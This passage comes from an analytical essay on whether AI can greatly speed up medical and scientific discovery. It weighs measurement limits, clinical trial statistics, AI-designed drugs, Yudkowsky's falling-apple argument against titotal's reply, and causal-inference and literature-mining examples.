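Critics on an internet forum made the opposite complaint, asking why progress should stop at the AI Amodei describes, which is somewhat smarter than the best people and much faster. They argued that such AI would soon help build better AI, and that civilisation could then spend many times more thought on each bottleneck than it has ever spent on any subject. One critic did not see how anyone could be confident that this would fail to find a way round the bottlenecks. Another argued that if tools can overcome the complexity of biology, researchers should also expect tools that speed up experiments in general, such as extremely small machines or humanlike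 robots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, goes further and claims that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very few observations.

Amodei anticipated part of this in a footnote. He expects AI to improve AI, but thinks the effect on science will be smaller than people imagine, because marginal returns fall as intelligence rises. The critics are right that he cannot rule out shortcuts nobody has thought of, but the possibility of a shortcut is not evidence of how much time it would save. If half of the six months of measurement in the earlier example were handling and half were waiting for cells to grow, robots that did the handling ten times as fast would reduce the total to 3.3 months. Reducing it further would require faster-growing cells or an experiment that did not involve growing cells.

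### Language as a source of structure

Sam Rodriques, who runs the non-profit AI laboratory FutureHouse, gives a separate reason to think that more biological data will not be enough. Machine-learning models work best on structured data, meaning data with a fixed form. For example, one model takes in a protein sequence and produces another, and a different model takes in a cell's state and a chemical and produces the cell's new state. In *AI Needs Natural Language to Give Structure to Biology*, Rodriques argues that biology is poorly structured and that real discoveries rarely fit such a form.

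Rodriques takes his examples from recent journals. In one paper, researchers found that active neurons in mice produce an RNA molecule that changes how DNA folds. The mice need this molecule for certain kinds of learning. In another, researchers found that skin cancer cells release a fatty substance that stops one type of immune cell from activating another. A model of RNA and DNA folding might represent the first result, but it could not represent the second. Rodriques worries that every discovery may need its own form of data. A model of every atom in an organism could represent them all, but scientists do not yet have a complete model of even one cell.

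Ordinary language can already describe all of these findings. Rodriques therefore favours language models that search the literature and use specialised programs, such as AlphaFold, as tools. FutureHouse used such a model to write a referenced article on almost every human gene that codes for a protein. Rodriques also expects good results from models trained on language together with DNA and protein data.

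Rodriques's argument gives reason to doubt that a large enough collection of cell measurements would produce discoveries by itself, but measurements are still needed. A language model might suggest that a tumour disables immune cells through a fatty substance, but someone had to experiment on mouse tumours to find out that it does. Rodriques relies on a few examples and on his difficulty imagining how a model trained only on biological data could have produced them. FutureHouse also builds the kind of system he recommends.

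### What the leaders of AI companies said in 2026

Amodei repeated his forecast several times in 2026, but admitted in July that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reported that he attributed this, in comments to the health publication STAT, to the abilities of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around research. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reported that he wrote on X in August that marketing campaigns about curing cancer would not win public trust, and that he expected early signs of progress in the coming months. He added that his father had died of hepatitis C a few years before the arrival of drugs that cure about 95 per cent of patients.

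One possible sign came in September, when Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had helped to discover a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes. In *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, Mion (2026) linked the discovery to Amodei's forecast. The discovery resembles that of CRISPR, since the raw material again already existed in nature.

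Much of the work AI does in laboratories still falls short of what Amodei's virtual biologist would do. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's new partners, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, were using Claude to speed up analysis, annotation and coordination.

It is also unclear when Amodei's deadline falls. The five to ten years in his essay begin when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. In November 2026, in a video for investors before Anthropic's sale of shares, he said that in less than ten years AI could make four diseases no longer major unsolved challenges for medicine. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay had made the timing conditional. The absence of cures in 2026 does not refute the forecast, because the five to ten years may not have begun.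 But if Amodei named a starting date, people could test his tenfold rate two years after it, when there should be about 20 major new discoveries instead of two.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has been less consistent. In March 2026 he promoted the story of an Australian who had used chatbots to help design a cancer vaccine for his dog. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer* (2026) noted that nobody had shown that the vaccine worked, and that the dog was also receiving an approved cancer drug, which more likely explained her improvement. In August he mocked people who offer the public a cure for cancer in return for control over the public's future, though he had himself written in 2025 about curing disease with ten gigawatts of computing power, as the Czech site SMARTmania recalled in *Šéf ChatGPT*. By October he was hoping only that AI would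 find a candidate treatment for a major disease within a couple of years, with testing and regulatory review still to follow, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in November, saying that the great medical advances people were still waiting for would come within 12 to 18 months, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026).

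Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold and now runs Isomorphic Labs, a company that Google's parent launched in 2021 to design drugs with AI. He says its mission is to "Solve All Disease". The company claims its software predicts how proteins and drug molecules fit together more than twice as accurately as the latest AlphaFold on the hardest cases in one test. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reported in August 2026 that nobody had independently repeated that result and that the company had not yet given any of its molecules to a person. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding on 17 November, Hassabis said the money would help move its first treatments "towards clinical trials".

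## The case that clinical testing is the limit: cancer

Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials turns out to be safe and effective, according to Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Companies normally test a drug in three phases. In phase I, researchers give it to 20 to 100 people to check its safety and find a dose. In phase II, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase III, they compare it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. A regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve it.

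People who think clinical testing is the limit argue that neither more laboratory data nor more intelligence would get treatments through these steps much sooner. *AI After Drug Development*, an interview with Abhishaike Mahajan of the cancer start-up Noetik, opens with the claim that "coming up with drug candidates isn't the bottleneck". Trials also collect data, so this position resembles the argument that measurements are the limit. But that argument is mostly about the facts people need to think of a treatment, while this one is about proving to a regulator that the treatment works, which even someone who understood the disease completely would have to do.

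### Knowledge without cures

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky (2026) argues that data, regulation and financial incentives hold back cancer treatment, rather than a lack of intelligence. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. She writes that medical knowledge, by some estimates, took 50 years to double in the 1950s and only 73 days by 2020, and that the world already has more brilliant scientists than it uses. If knowledge and talent were the limit, she would expect many more cures by now. Yet the five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer rose only from 20 to 21.9 per cent in 14 years.

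The history is weaker evidence than Javorsky suggests. Estimates of how fast knowledge doubles measure the amount of medical information, which is a poor measure of how well anyone reasons with it. She also describes cancer mortality and drug approvals as largely flat, but the American Cancer Society reports that the age-adjusted US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) notes a rise in approvals from about 2012. Slow progress would also fit Amodei's view that a few exceptional researchers make most of the discoveries, since adding ordinary researchers would then help little.

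The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees with much of Javorsky's essay but thinks she plays down the need for better algorithms. Javorsky also makes a point about incentives, which is separate from all three positions. AI helped researchers discover the antibiotic halicin, which they validated in 2020, but patients still cannot get it. Javorsky attributes this to the low profits from antibiotics.

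### Two hundred diseases

Cancer is more than 200 diseases, as Transformer points out, and they affect different combinations of cell types and parts of the body. Researchers who find a drug for one usually have to test it again for another. Doctors also divide single cancers into subtypes. The breast cancer drug trastuzumab, for example, works against tumours that make too much of the protein HER2 and does little for other patients. Dividing a cancer into more subtypes helps doctors choose a treatment but leaves fewer patients for each trial.

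The cells within one tumour differ too, which allows the tumour to evolve. Suppose a tumour contains a billion cells, and one in ten million carries a mutation that protects it from a drug. The drug kills all but about 100 cells, and a scan shows no tumour. If those cells double every month, the tumour will be back to a billion cells in about 23 months. A six-month trial would have counted the patient as a success.

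Better reasoning might suggest adding a second drug that cells can resist only through a different mutation. If the two mutations were independent, the chance that any of the billion cells had both would be about one in 100,000. But only a trial could show whether tumours would survive in some other way and whether patients could tolerate both drugs.

Doctors cannot watch a tumour evolve, because analysis kills the cells they sample, and a biopsy may not represent the whole tumour. Biologists' standard list of the "hallmarks" of cancer grew from six in 2000 to at least 14 in 2022. Javorsky attributes this growth to better measurement, which revealed more complexity.

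### How well laboratory tests predict results in patients

Researchers can try only a few drugs in people, so they use tests on cells and animals to choose which ones. For Scannell and Bosley, the most important quality of such a test is its predictive validity, meaning how closely its ranking of drugs would match their ranking in patients. They express it as a correlation, ρ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a test that is no better than chance. Predictive validity differs from reliability, which is how consistently a test gives the same answer when repeated. Using more mice makes an experiment more reliable, but if the drug affects mice and people differently, the result will still be a poor predictor of the drug's effect in people.

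Their model gives each drug a laboratory score and a true value in patients, both of which follow a bell curve. A simplified version shows why ρ matters so much. If researchers test many compounds and pick the one with the highest laboratory score, then on average

value in patients = ρ × highest laboratory score

with both measured in standard deviations above the average compound. The highest score rises only slowly as researchers test more compounds.

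| Compounds tested | Highest laboratory score | Value in patients if ρ = 0.4 | Value in patients if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.75 | 2.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.95 | 2.43 |

Testing 10,000 compounds with ρ = 0.5 gives about the same result as testing a million with ρ = 0.4. In Scannell and Bosley's full model, a gain of 0.1 in ρ can likewise offset a tenfold or even hundredfold difference in the number of compounds. They also modelled four tests in a row, each with a pass mark that a tenth of all compounds would reach. With correlations of 0.9, researchers would screen 22 compounds for each good one they found, and 9 per cent of their choices would be wrong. With correlations of 0.3, those figures would rise to about 739 compounds and 52 per cent.

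An AI system that only proposes more molecules therefore adds little if the test for choosing among them is poor. It could help much more by improving the test, perhaps with an accurate model of a human cell. But to find out whether a new test is predictive, researchers must compare its results with results in patients, and they cannot put large numbers of drugs through several laboratory tests and then into people. Scannell and Bosley accept that estimates of predictive validity will be educated guesses at best.

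They suggest that predictive validity explains why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even as laboratory methods became far more productive. In their account, researchers found drugs for the diseases that had good laboratory models, then moved to diseases with poor ones. This is a hypothesis, since nobody measured predictive validity over those decades. They think drug approvals have risen since about 2012 because of better models for particular cancer subtypes and other rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

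Many laboratory findings about cancer may not be reliable. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes an analysis by Begley and Ellis of 53 landmark cancer studies, in which the main findings of only six could be reproduced. It adds that such figures should be treated with caution because "reproducibility" has no clear definition.

Human genetics can do better, because its evidence comes from people. Some people inherit a variant that makes a protein less active, much as a drug would, and their health gives a hint of what the drug might do. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that a drug programme was 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to approval if genetic evidence linked the drug's target (the molecule, usually a protein, that it acts on) to the disease. Programmes with genetic support may also have other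 advantages, such as a better-understood disease, so the genetic evidence may not account for the whole difference. The finding also fits the view that intelligence is the limit, since much of the genetic data already exists.

### How many deaths a trial needs

A trial of a cancer drug meant to prolong life has to last until enough patients have died. Suppose half the patients take the new drug and half get the existing treatment. The hazard ratio, HR, is the death rate in the first group divided by the death rate in the second, so a drug that cuts the rate by 20 per cent has an HR of 0.8. Statisticians work with its natural logarithm, ln HR, which is zero if the drug makes no difference.

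With d deaths split about equally, each group contributes a variance of about 1/(d/2) to the estimate of ln HR. The two add up to 4/d, which makes the standard error 2/√d. By convention, a result counts as significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5 per cent of the time with a useless drug. For a good drug to have an 80 per cent chance of passing, its true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line:

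|ln HR| = (1.96 + 0.84) × 2/√d

Solving for d gives the number of deaths needed:

d = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

The table also shows how long the trial would take with 1,000 patients who all joined on the same day, if half of those on the existing treatment died within two years and the death rates stayed constant. (The death counts use the constants before rounding.)

| Cut in death rate | HR | Deaths needed | Time with 1,000 patients |
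|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 2,829 | Impossible: more deaths than patients |
| 20% | 0.8 | 631 | 3.2 years |
| 30% | 0.7 | 247 | 1 year |
| 50% | 0.5 | 66 | 3 months |
| 75% | 0.25 | 17 | 1 month |

To show that a drug works, a trial needs about a tenth as many deaths if the drug halves the death rate as it does if the drug cuts the rate by 20 per cent. If AI can design much better drugs, it can therefore make trials much shorter. Recruiting 1,000 patients takes a long time, and a company with such an effective drug would probably recruit fewer. With 200 patients, the trial would last about 19 months.

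However, reasoning cannot remove the wait altogether. Even if a drug prevented every death, a trial could not show this until some patients in the comparison group had died. If five patients died, all of them in that group, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result one time in 16. With six deaths it would be one in 32, which is below the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

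The wait is also longer when fewer patients die each year. If the death rate on the existing treatment were 5 per cent a year, a trial of 1,000 patients would take about 22 months to detect the effect of a drug that halved the rate and about 22 years for one that cut it by 20 per cent.

Cancer also varies between patients, which adds to the problem. Javorsky points out that a drug that works very well in 30 per cent of patients may fail its trial. If it halves the death rate in those patients and does nothing for the rest, the overall HR starts at about 0.85, and the trial needs about 1,190 deaths to detect the benefit. If researchers could identify the 30 per cent beforehand and enrol only them, the trial would need only 66. Researchers would have to screen more than three patients, on average, for each one they enrolled, but the trial would still be far smaller. AI could help by finding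 what distinguishes the patients who benefit, if somebody has measured it.

Patients also need to know that a drug is safe. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 patients, however well the drug works.

### Drugs designed with AI

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) counted results up to the end of 2023. Of the drugs discovered with AI, 21 of 24 had succeeded in phase I and 4 of 10 in phase II. The FDA's usual figures, quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, are about 70 per cent for phase I and 33 per cent for phase II. With so few AI-discovered drugs tested, their true success rates could be anywhere from about 68 to 97 per cent in phase I and from 12 to 74 per cent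 in phase II.

Phase I mainly tests safety, so the count fits the idea that AI is good at designing safe molecules but not much better than people at choosing what those molecules should do. If the phase I and phase II rates held up and phase III success stayed at the 57.8 per cent average that Teslo gives, a drug's chance of getting through all three phases would rise from about 13 to about 20 per cent. About four in five drugs would still fail.

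Individual drugs have since provided more evidence. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, its drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a phase IIa trial that Xu and colleagues published in 2025, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo. The trial was mainly a test of safety, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the difference between these two groups only about 1.8 standard errors from zero.

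As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from the Japanese company Takeda. It beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026), and the FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

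People dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Another drug, Sotyktu, acts on the same protein, TYK2, so the result is better evidence that computers can improve a molecule than that they can work out what causes a disease.

China's regulator has given conditional approval to Mprosevir, a drug for mild to moderate COVID-19, according to *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* in the state-run Global Times. The newspaper reports that the drug took three and a half years from the discovery of the molecule to the end of its trials. A chemical screen of 49 billion compounds left just over 100 candidates, and an AI model narrowed them to nine, six of which proved highly active. AI saved the team from testing about 90 molecules, but the chemical screen had already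 ruled out nearly all the compounds. Trials of COVID-19 drugs can also be quick, because most patients recover within a couple of weeks.

None of these three drugs treats cancer, and none of their trials had to wait to see how long patients lived.

### Faster approval or faster trials

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for changes to drug approval rules. He writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, partly because the rules assume that many candidates do not work or are unsafe. He expects AI to produce so many new drugs that the system will be overloaded. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI methods in place of some experiments. For example, software might predict whether a drug is toxic, so that companies need not test it on several animal species. Companies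 might also use existing data in place of some of the patients in a comparison group. He also wants a more flexible route to approval for drugs that work unexpectedly well.

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, had already answered an earlier version of this argument. Amodei had speculated in an interview that trials might take one year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo replied that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed.

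The formula supports her on that point, since a trial would have to record 631 deaths to prove that a drug cuts the death rate by 20 per cent, even if the drug were certain to do so. But Amodei also predicts in his June essay that new drugs will have larger effects, which the formula shows would allow smaller trials. Their disagreement about speed therefore depends partly on whether AI produces drugs that work much better or only drugs that fail less often.

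Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Rats whose ovaries scientists have removed lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and they predict the effects of drugs so well that 83.7 per cent of phase III trials succeed. Yet only two drugs for osteoporosis remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, companies must typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Scannell and Bosley suggested that a shortage of good laboratory models may be the main constraint on drug development, but it does not seem to be the constraint here. (Cheap existing drugs may also have discouraged investors.)

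Trials can finish sooner if regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. Cancer trials benefit from this more than osteoporosis trials do. The FDA accepts short-term surrogates in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of approvals for solid tumours. Teslo cites a 2015 study by the economists Budish, Roin and Williams that found blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private research money than solid tumours. They attributed the gap to the shorter wait before a drug can go on sale.

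But a surrogate can mislead. The tumour that vanished from the scan, for example, returned 23 months later. So each surrogate needs checking against real outcomes, as a blood test for lifespan would. Javorsky calls this work "the highest-leverage technical problem in medicine", and Amodei hopes AI will speed it up. Teslo agrees that AI can help with the analysis, but in her account of the 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate, the main obstacles lay outside the science. Different companies held the trial data, few people would fund work that benefited everyone, and the approval process was slow and opaque.

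Teslo wants the United States to copy Australia, where an ethics committee can approve most early trials and the researchers only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry told her informally that Australian trial sites take about half as long to start giving drugs to patients. She argues that AI cannot learn to design much better drugs without data from small early trials, which show how a drug behaves in the human body.

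How sceptical a regulator should be depends on what share of drugs work. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials that have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a benefit in one that doesn't. If ten of the drugs work, the regulator will approve eight of them and about two useless ones. Approving all 100 without trials would let through 90 useless drugs. If 95 of the 100 worked, approving them all would let through only five useless drugs, whereas the trials would reject 19 good ones. Amodei's case for less scepticism would then be strong, at least for drugs known to be safe. But nobody could know that 95 in 100 worked until a large number of AI-designed drugs had been through ordinary trials.

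## How much can be inferred from data that already exist

Drug trials are necessary because nobody can yet predict from existing knowledge what a new drug will do in patients. The three positions first disagree about whether a much better reasoner could, and more generally about how far reasoning can replace new measurements. The boldest claim on this question comes from a short story.

### Three frames of a falling apple

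Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people as gifted as Einstein are common. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, and in a month and a half they spell out about four million bits. People work out that the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A new picture arrives every ten years, and from a handful of them people infer the physics of another universe. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he observed. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple on a webcam would have general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame.

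Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what can be inferred from data. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so 20 bits could at best single out one possibility among about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A single frame from a cheap webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, contains more than seven million bits. By that measure, three frames are more than enough to pick out any law of physics that fits on a page. But Yudkowsky also notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, so the frames can identify the law of gravity only if enough of their bits depend on it.

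The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argued in 2023 that hardly any of the bits a camera records are useful for scientific inference. A 400-megapixel camera produces a great many bits even with its lens cap on, but they contain almost no information about the scene in front of it.

According to the reply, the first few frames would be very informative. If the apple had turned slightly between two frames, a superintelligence could infer that it was a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third frame could show that its speed was changing. It would be harder to infer why. The apple and the Earth may attract each other because they have mass, as Newton proposed. But the camera might also be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the apple might have some unseen property like electric charge. Newton's explanation would even look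 far-fetched from the frames alone, because it requires an off-screen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple.

A reasoner that guessed that masses attract still could not learn from webcam footage how the attraction weakens with distance, because the differences are far too small for any webcam to measure. Near the ground, gravity weakens with each metre of height by about three parts in ten million under Newton's inverse-square law, and would weaken by about five parts in ten million under an inverse-cube law. General relativity changes Newton's prediction there by roughly one part in a billion.

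Perhaps a video of two apples would show them attracting each other. If each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

In ten seconds this force would move each apple about 1.3 nanometres. (The figure in the reply is about a tenth of that, because of an error in calculating the acceleration.) If a pixel covered one millimetre, the movement would be about a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times as strong.

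If the breeze were pure noise, averaging about 6 × 10¹⁹ videos would reduce its effect to the size of the gravitational attraction between the apples. But titotal points out that two apples side by side may change the airflow in a way that pushes them together. The air would then be a confounder, and averaging more videos would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

In 1798, Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, a type of experiment that titotal says "cannot be conducted by accident." Cavendish used lead balls of about 160 kilograms to strengthen the pull and hung much smaller balls from a delicate balance that twisted in response. He enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts, and moved the heavy balls from one side to the other so that any steady disturbance would cancel out.

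### Considering a theory and confirming it

Much of this criticism is directed at a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. He wrote that the reasoner would consider general relativity but might prefer Newton's theory. By Bayes' rule, frames that are equally probable under both theories leave the odds between them unchanged, so they eliminate neither. A reasoner that knew enough mathematics could therefore keep general relativity as a candidate throughout. titotal mentions this weaker reading but sets it aside because inventing equations is not the same as deducing that they describe the world.

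Yudkowsky may well be right on the weaker reading, but the reasoner could do little with its list of theories until somebody made a measurement that separated them. In his story, too, two theories survive years of study of the first picture. The second picture rules out one of them, and the third forces a major change to the other. After that, new pictures add almost nothing.

An ideal reasoner can choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. In Solomonoff induction, the mathematical ideal Yudkowsky appeals to, a theory's starting weight halves for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. A theory that is ten bits shorter than its rival therefore starts out about a thousand times as probable. Preferring simpler theories has worked well in physics but is less reliable for cells, because evolution often leaves complicated arrangements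 in place as long as they work.

A real AI system would also start with all of published science, and titotal agrees that it would be far less constrained than the imaginary one. The history of general relativity supports Yudkowsky's argument here. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein explained the difference in 1915 without a new measurement of Mercury. He also relied on decades of experiments with light and electricity. Most physicists were convinced only after 1919, when astronomers photographed a solar eclipse to check his prediction that the Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree.

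### Cause and correlation

Much of the published record comes from observation without intervention, and such data often fit several causal explanations equally well. Suppose a biologist measures the activity of gene A, the amount of protein B and the growth rate C in thousands of tumours. All three tend to rise and fall together, but among tumours with the same amount of B, she finds no relation between A and C. Gene A might raise the level of B, which speeds up growth. Growth might instead raise B, which activates A. Or B might drive both A and C.

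If the relationships are linear, with a correlation of 0.8 between A and B and 0.5 between B and C, each of these explanations predicts the same correlation between A and C:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Data from another million tumours would only confirm the 0.4. Observation can rule out some alternatives, such as A and C being independent causes of B, because then A and C would not be correlated with each other. But the biologist has to intervene to choose among the remaining three.

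| Explanation | What changes if she switches off A | What changes if she removes B |
|---|---|---|
| A affects B, which affects C | B and C | C only |
| C affects B, which affects A | Nothing else | A only |
| B affects both A and C | Nothing else | A and C |

Removing B answers the question in one experiment, while switching off A could leave two possible explanations, so a biologist who thinks ahead can avoid an extra experiment.

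How much can good planning save? Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out the answer for an idealised case. Even three variables allow 25 different causal diagrams. Researchers who set one variable at random in each experiment may need as many as N − 1 experiments to find the right diagram for N variables. If they can set any number of variables at random at the same time, they need at most

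log₂(N) + 1

experiments, rounded down to a whole number.

The saving comes from testing many pairs of variables at once. To determine how two variables are related, researchers need one experiment that randomises one variable and leaves the other alone, and a second that, for example, leaves both alone. With eight variables, they could label each with a three-digit binary number from 000 to 111. In the first experiment they randomise every variable whose first digit is 1, and in the second and third experiments they do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so at least one of these experiments randomises only one variable of the pair. A fourth experiment, with no intervention, leaves both variables in every pair alone.

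The saving grows with the number of variables. For the roughly 20,000 human genes, the formulas in the paper give these totals:

| Genes randomised at once | Experiments that suffice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19,999 |
| Up to 10 | About 5,300 |
| Up to 100 | About 860 |
| Any number | 15 |

People who think intelligence is the limit have in mind gains like the fall from 19,999 experiments to 15. But the calculation assumes that each experiment reveals the exact statistical relationships among the variables, which in practice could take an enormous number of cells. The 15 experiments would also change thousands of genes in every cell, which few cells would survive. Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that there are no unmeasured common causes, no bias in choosing the samples and no feedback loops, but cells have many feedback loops. The finished diagram would show which genes affect which, but not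 how strongly, so a drug developer would still have many of the 200 million pairs to investigate.

### Abundant data at the wrong energy

Particle physics has far better theories than biology and an enormous amount of data. The Large Hadron Collider can produce around a billion proton collisions a second. But Amodei concedes that greater intelligence would probably not add much without a bigger accelerator.

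The reason is that a particle too heavy for an accelerator to produce usually has only a slight influence on the collisions that physicists can observe. If the collisions have energy E and producing the particle would take energy M, it typically changes the measured rates by a fraction of about

(E/M)²

A particle too heavy for an experiment to produce can still change the rates of the events it records, by a fraction of roughly (E/M)², where E is the available energy and M is the particle's mass expressed as energy. Random variation in a count of n events is about 1/√n of the total, so detecting the change takes roughly (M/E)⁴ events. If the particle's mass is ten times the available energy, the rates change by about 1 per cent, and physicists need about 10,000 events to detect it. At a hundred times the energy, the change is 0.01 per cent and they need about 100 million. A calibration error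 of 0.1 per cent would hide that change however many events they recorded. Theories that differ only in their heavy particles therefore make nearly the same predictions, and existing data cannot distinguish them. Doubling the available energy would make the change four times as large and reduce the number of events needed by a factor of 16.

In an older case, reasoning revealed a gap in a theory that the data did not show. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi wrote a theory of beta decay, a form of radioactivity, that worked well without the W boson, the particle now known to be responsible. Beta decay releases about one million electronvolts, while making a W boson takes about 80 billion. The particle's mass therefore altered the results by less than one part in a billion, too little for physicists to have noticed in the data. But they noticed that the theory would give impossible probabilities at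 much higher energies, so something had to be missing. By combining a better theory with other experiments, they predicted the W boson's approximate mass before CERN found it in 1983.

Physicists had worked out the energy range in which to look for the Higgs boson, but they still had to build the Large Hadron Collider to find it. Since its discovery in 2012, they have had no comparable argument for the energy at which the next new particle must appear.

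### Discoveries in the library

The best evidence that much can still be inferred from existing data comes from published facts that nobody had put together. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the classic example in 1986 as *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. Some medical papers reported that these patients had unusually thick blood and that their blood vessels narrowed too readily. Other papers reported that fish oil made blood thinner and vessels less prone to narrowing. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other. Swanson connected their findings and, without running any experiments, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

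A small randomised trial in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients with Raynaud's alone, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another illness. The hypothesis came from earlier papers, but those papers could not show which patients would benefit.

Machines can now search for such links on a far larger scale, which makes false leads a bigger problem. Among 10,000 medical topics there are about 50 million possible pairs. Suppose that one pair in a thousand has a real and useful connection. A system that recognised 90 per cent of the real connections and wrongly accepted 5 per cent of the others would suggest about 2.5 million links, of which fewer than 2 per cent would be real. If better reasoning reduced the false acceptances to 0.1 per cent, nearly half of the suggestions would be real. That would greatly reduce the laboratory work, but researchers would still have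 to test the suggestions to find the real links.

Robin, an AI system from Rodriques's laboratory FutureHouse, has gone a step beyond Swanson. Writing in the Hindustan Times, the microbiologist Anirban Mahapatra describes how researchers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin went through 551 papers in half an hour and suggested that a drug might work by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. People then tested several of the drugs it suggested, and two improved the cells' ability to do so, though nobody has shown that either drug preserves sight. Robin analysed these results and proposed what to try next.

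Mahapatra also describes Biomni, an AI research assistant that finds data, chooses software and writes code. It analysed 458 files from wearable sensors in less than an hour, which its developers thought would take a person about 60 hours. It also planned a cloning experiment, including the pieces of DNA and the laboratory steps, which scientists carried out successfully. These results show that AI can save much skilled labour. They are weaker evidence that existing data contain undiscovered facts. The cloning experiment tested whether Biomni could plan a procedure, and analysing the sensor files faster added no information to them.

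### The enzyme in the database

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* that Claude had made a discovery in DNA databases "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked it to look for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the search covered 1.9 billion protein clusters. Conventional software sorts such data by features chosen beforehand, so it can miss an oddity that nobody thought to look for.

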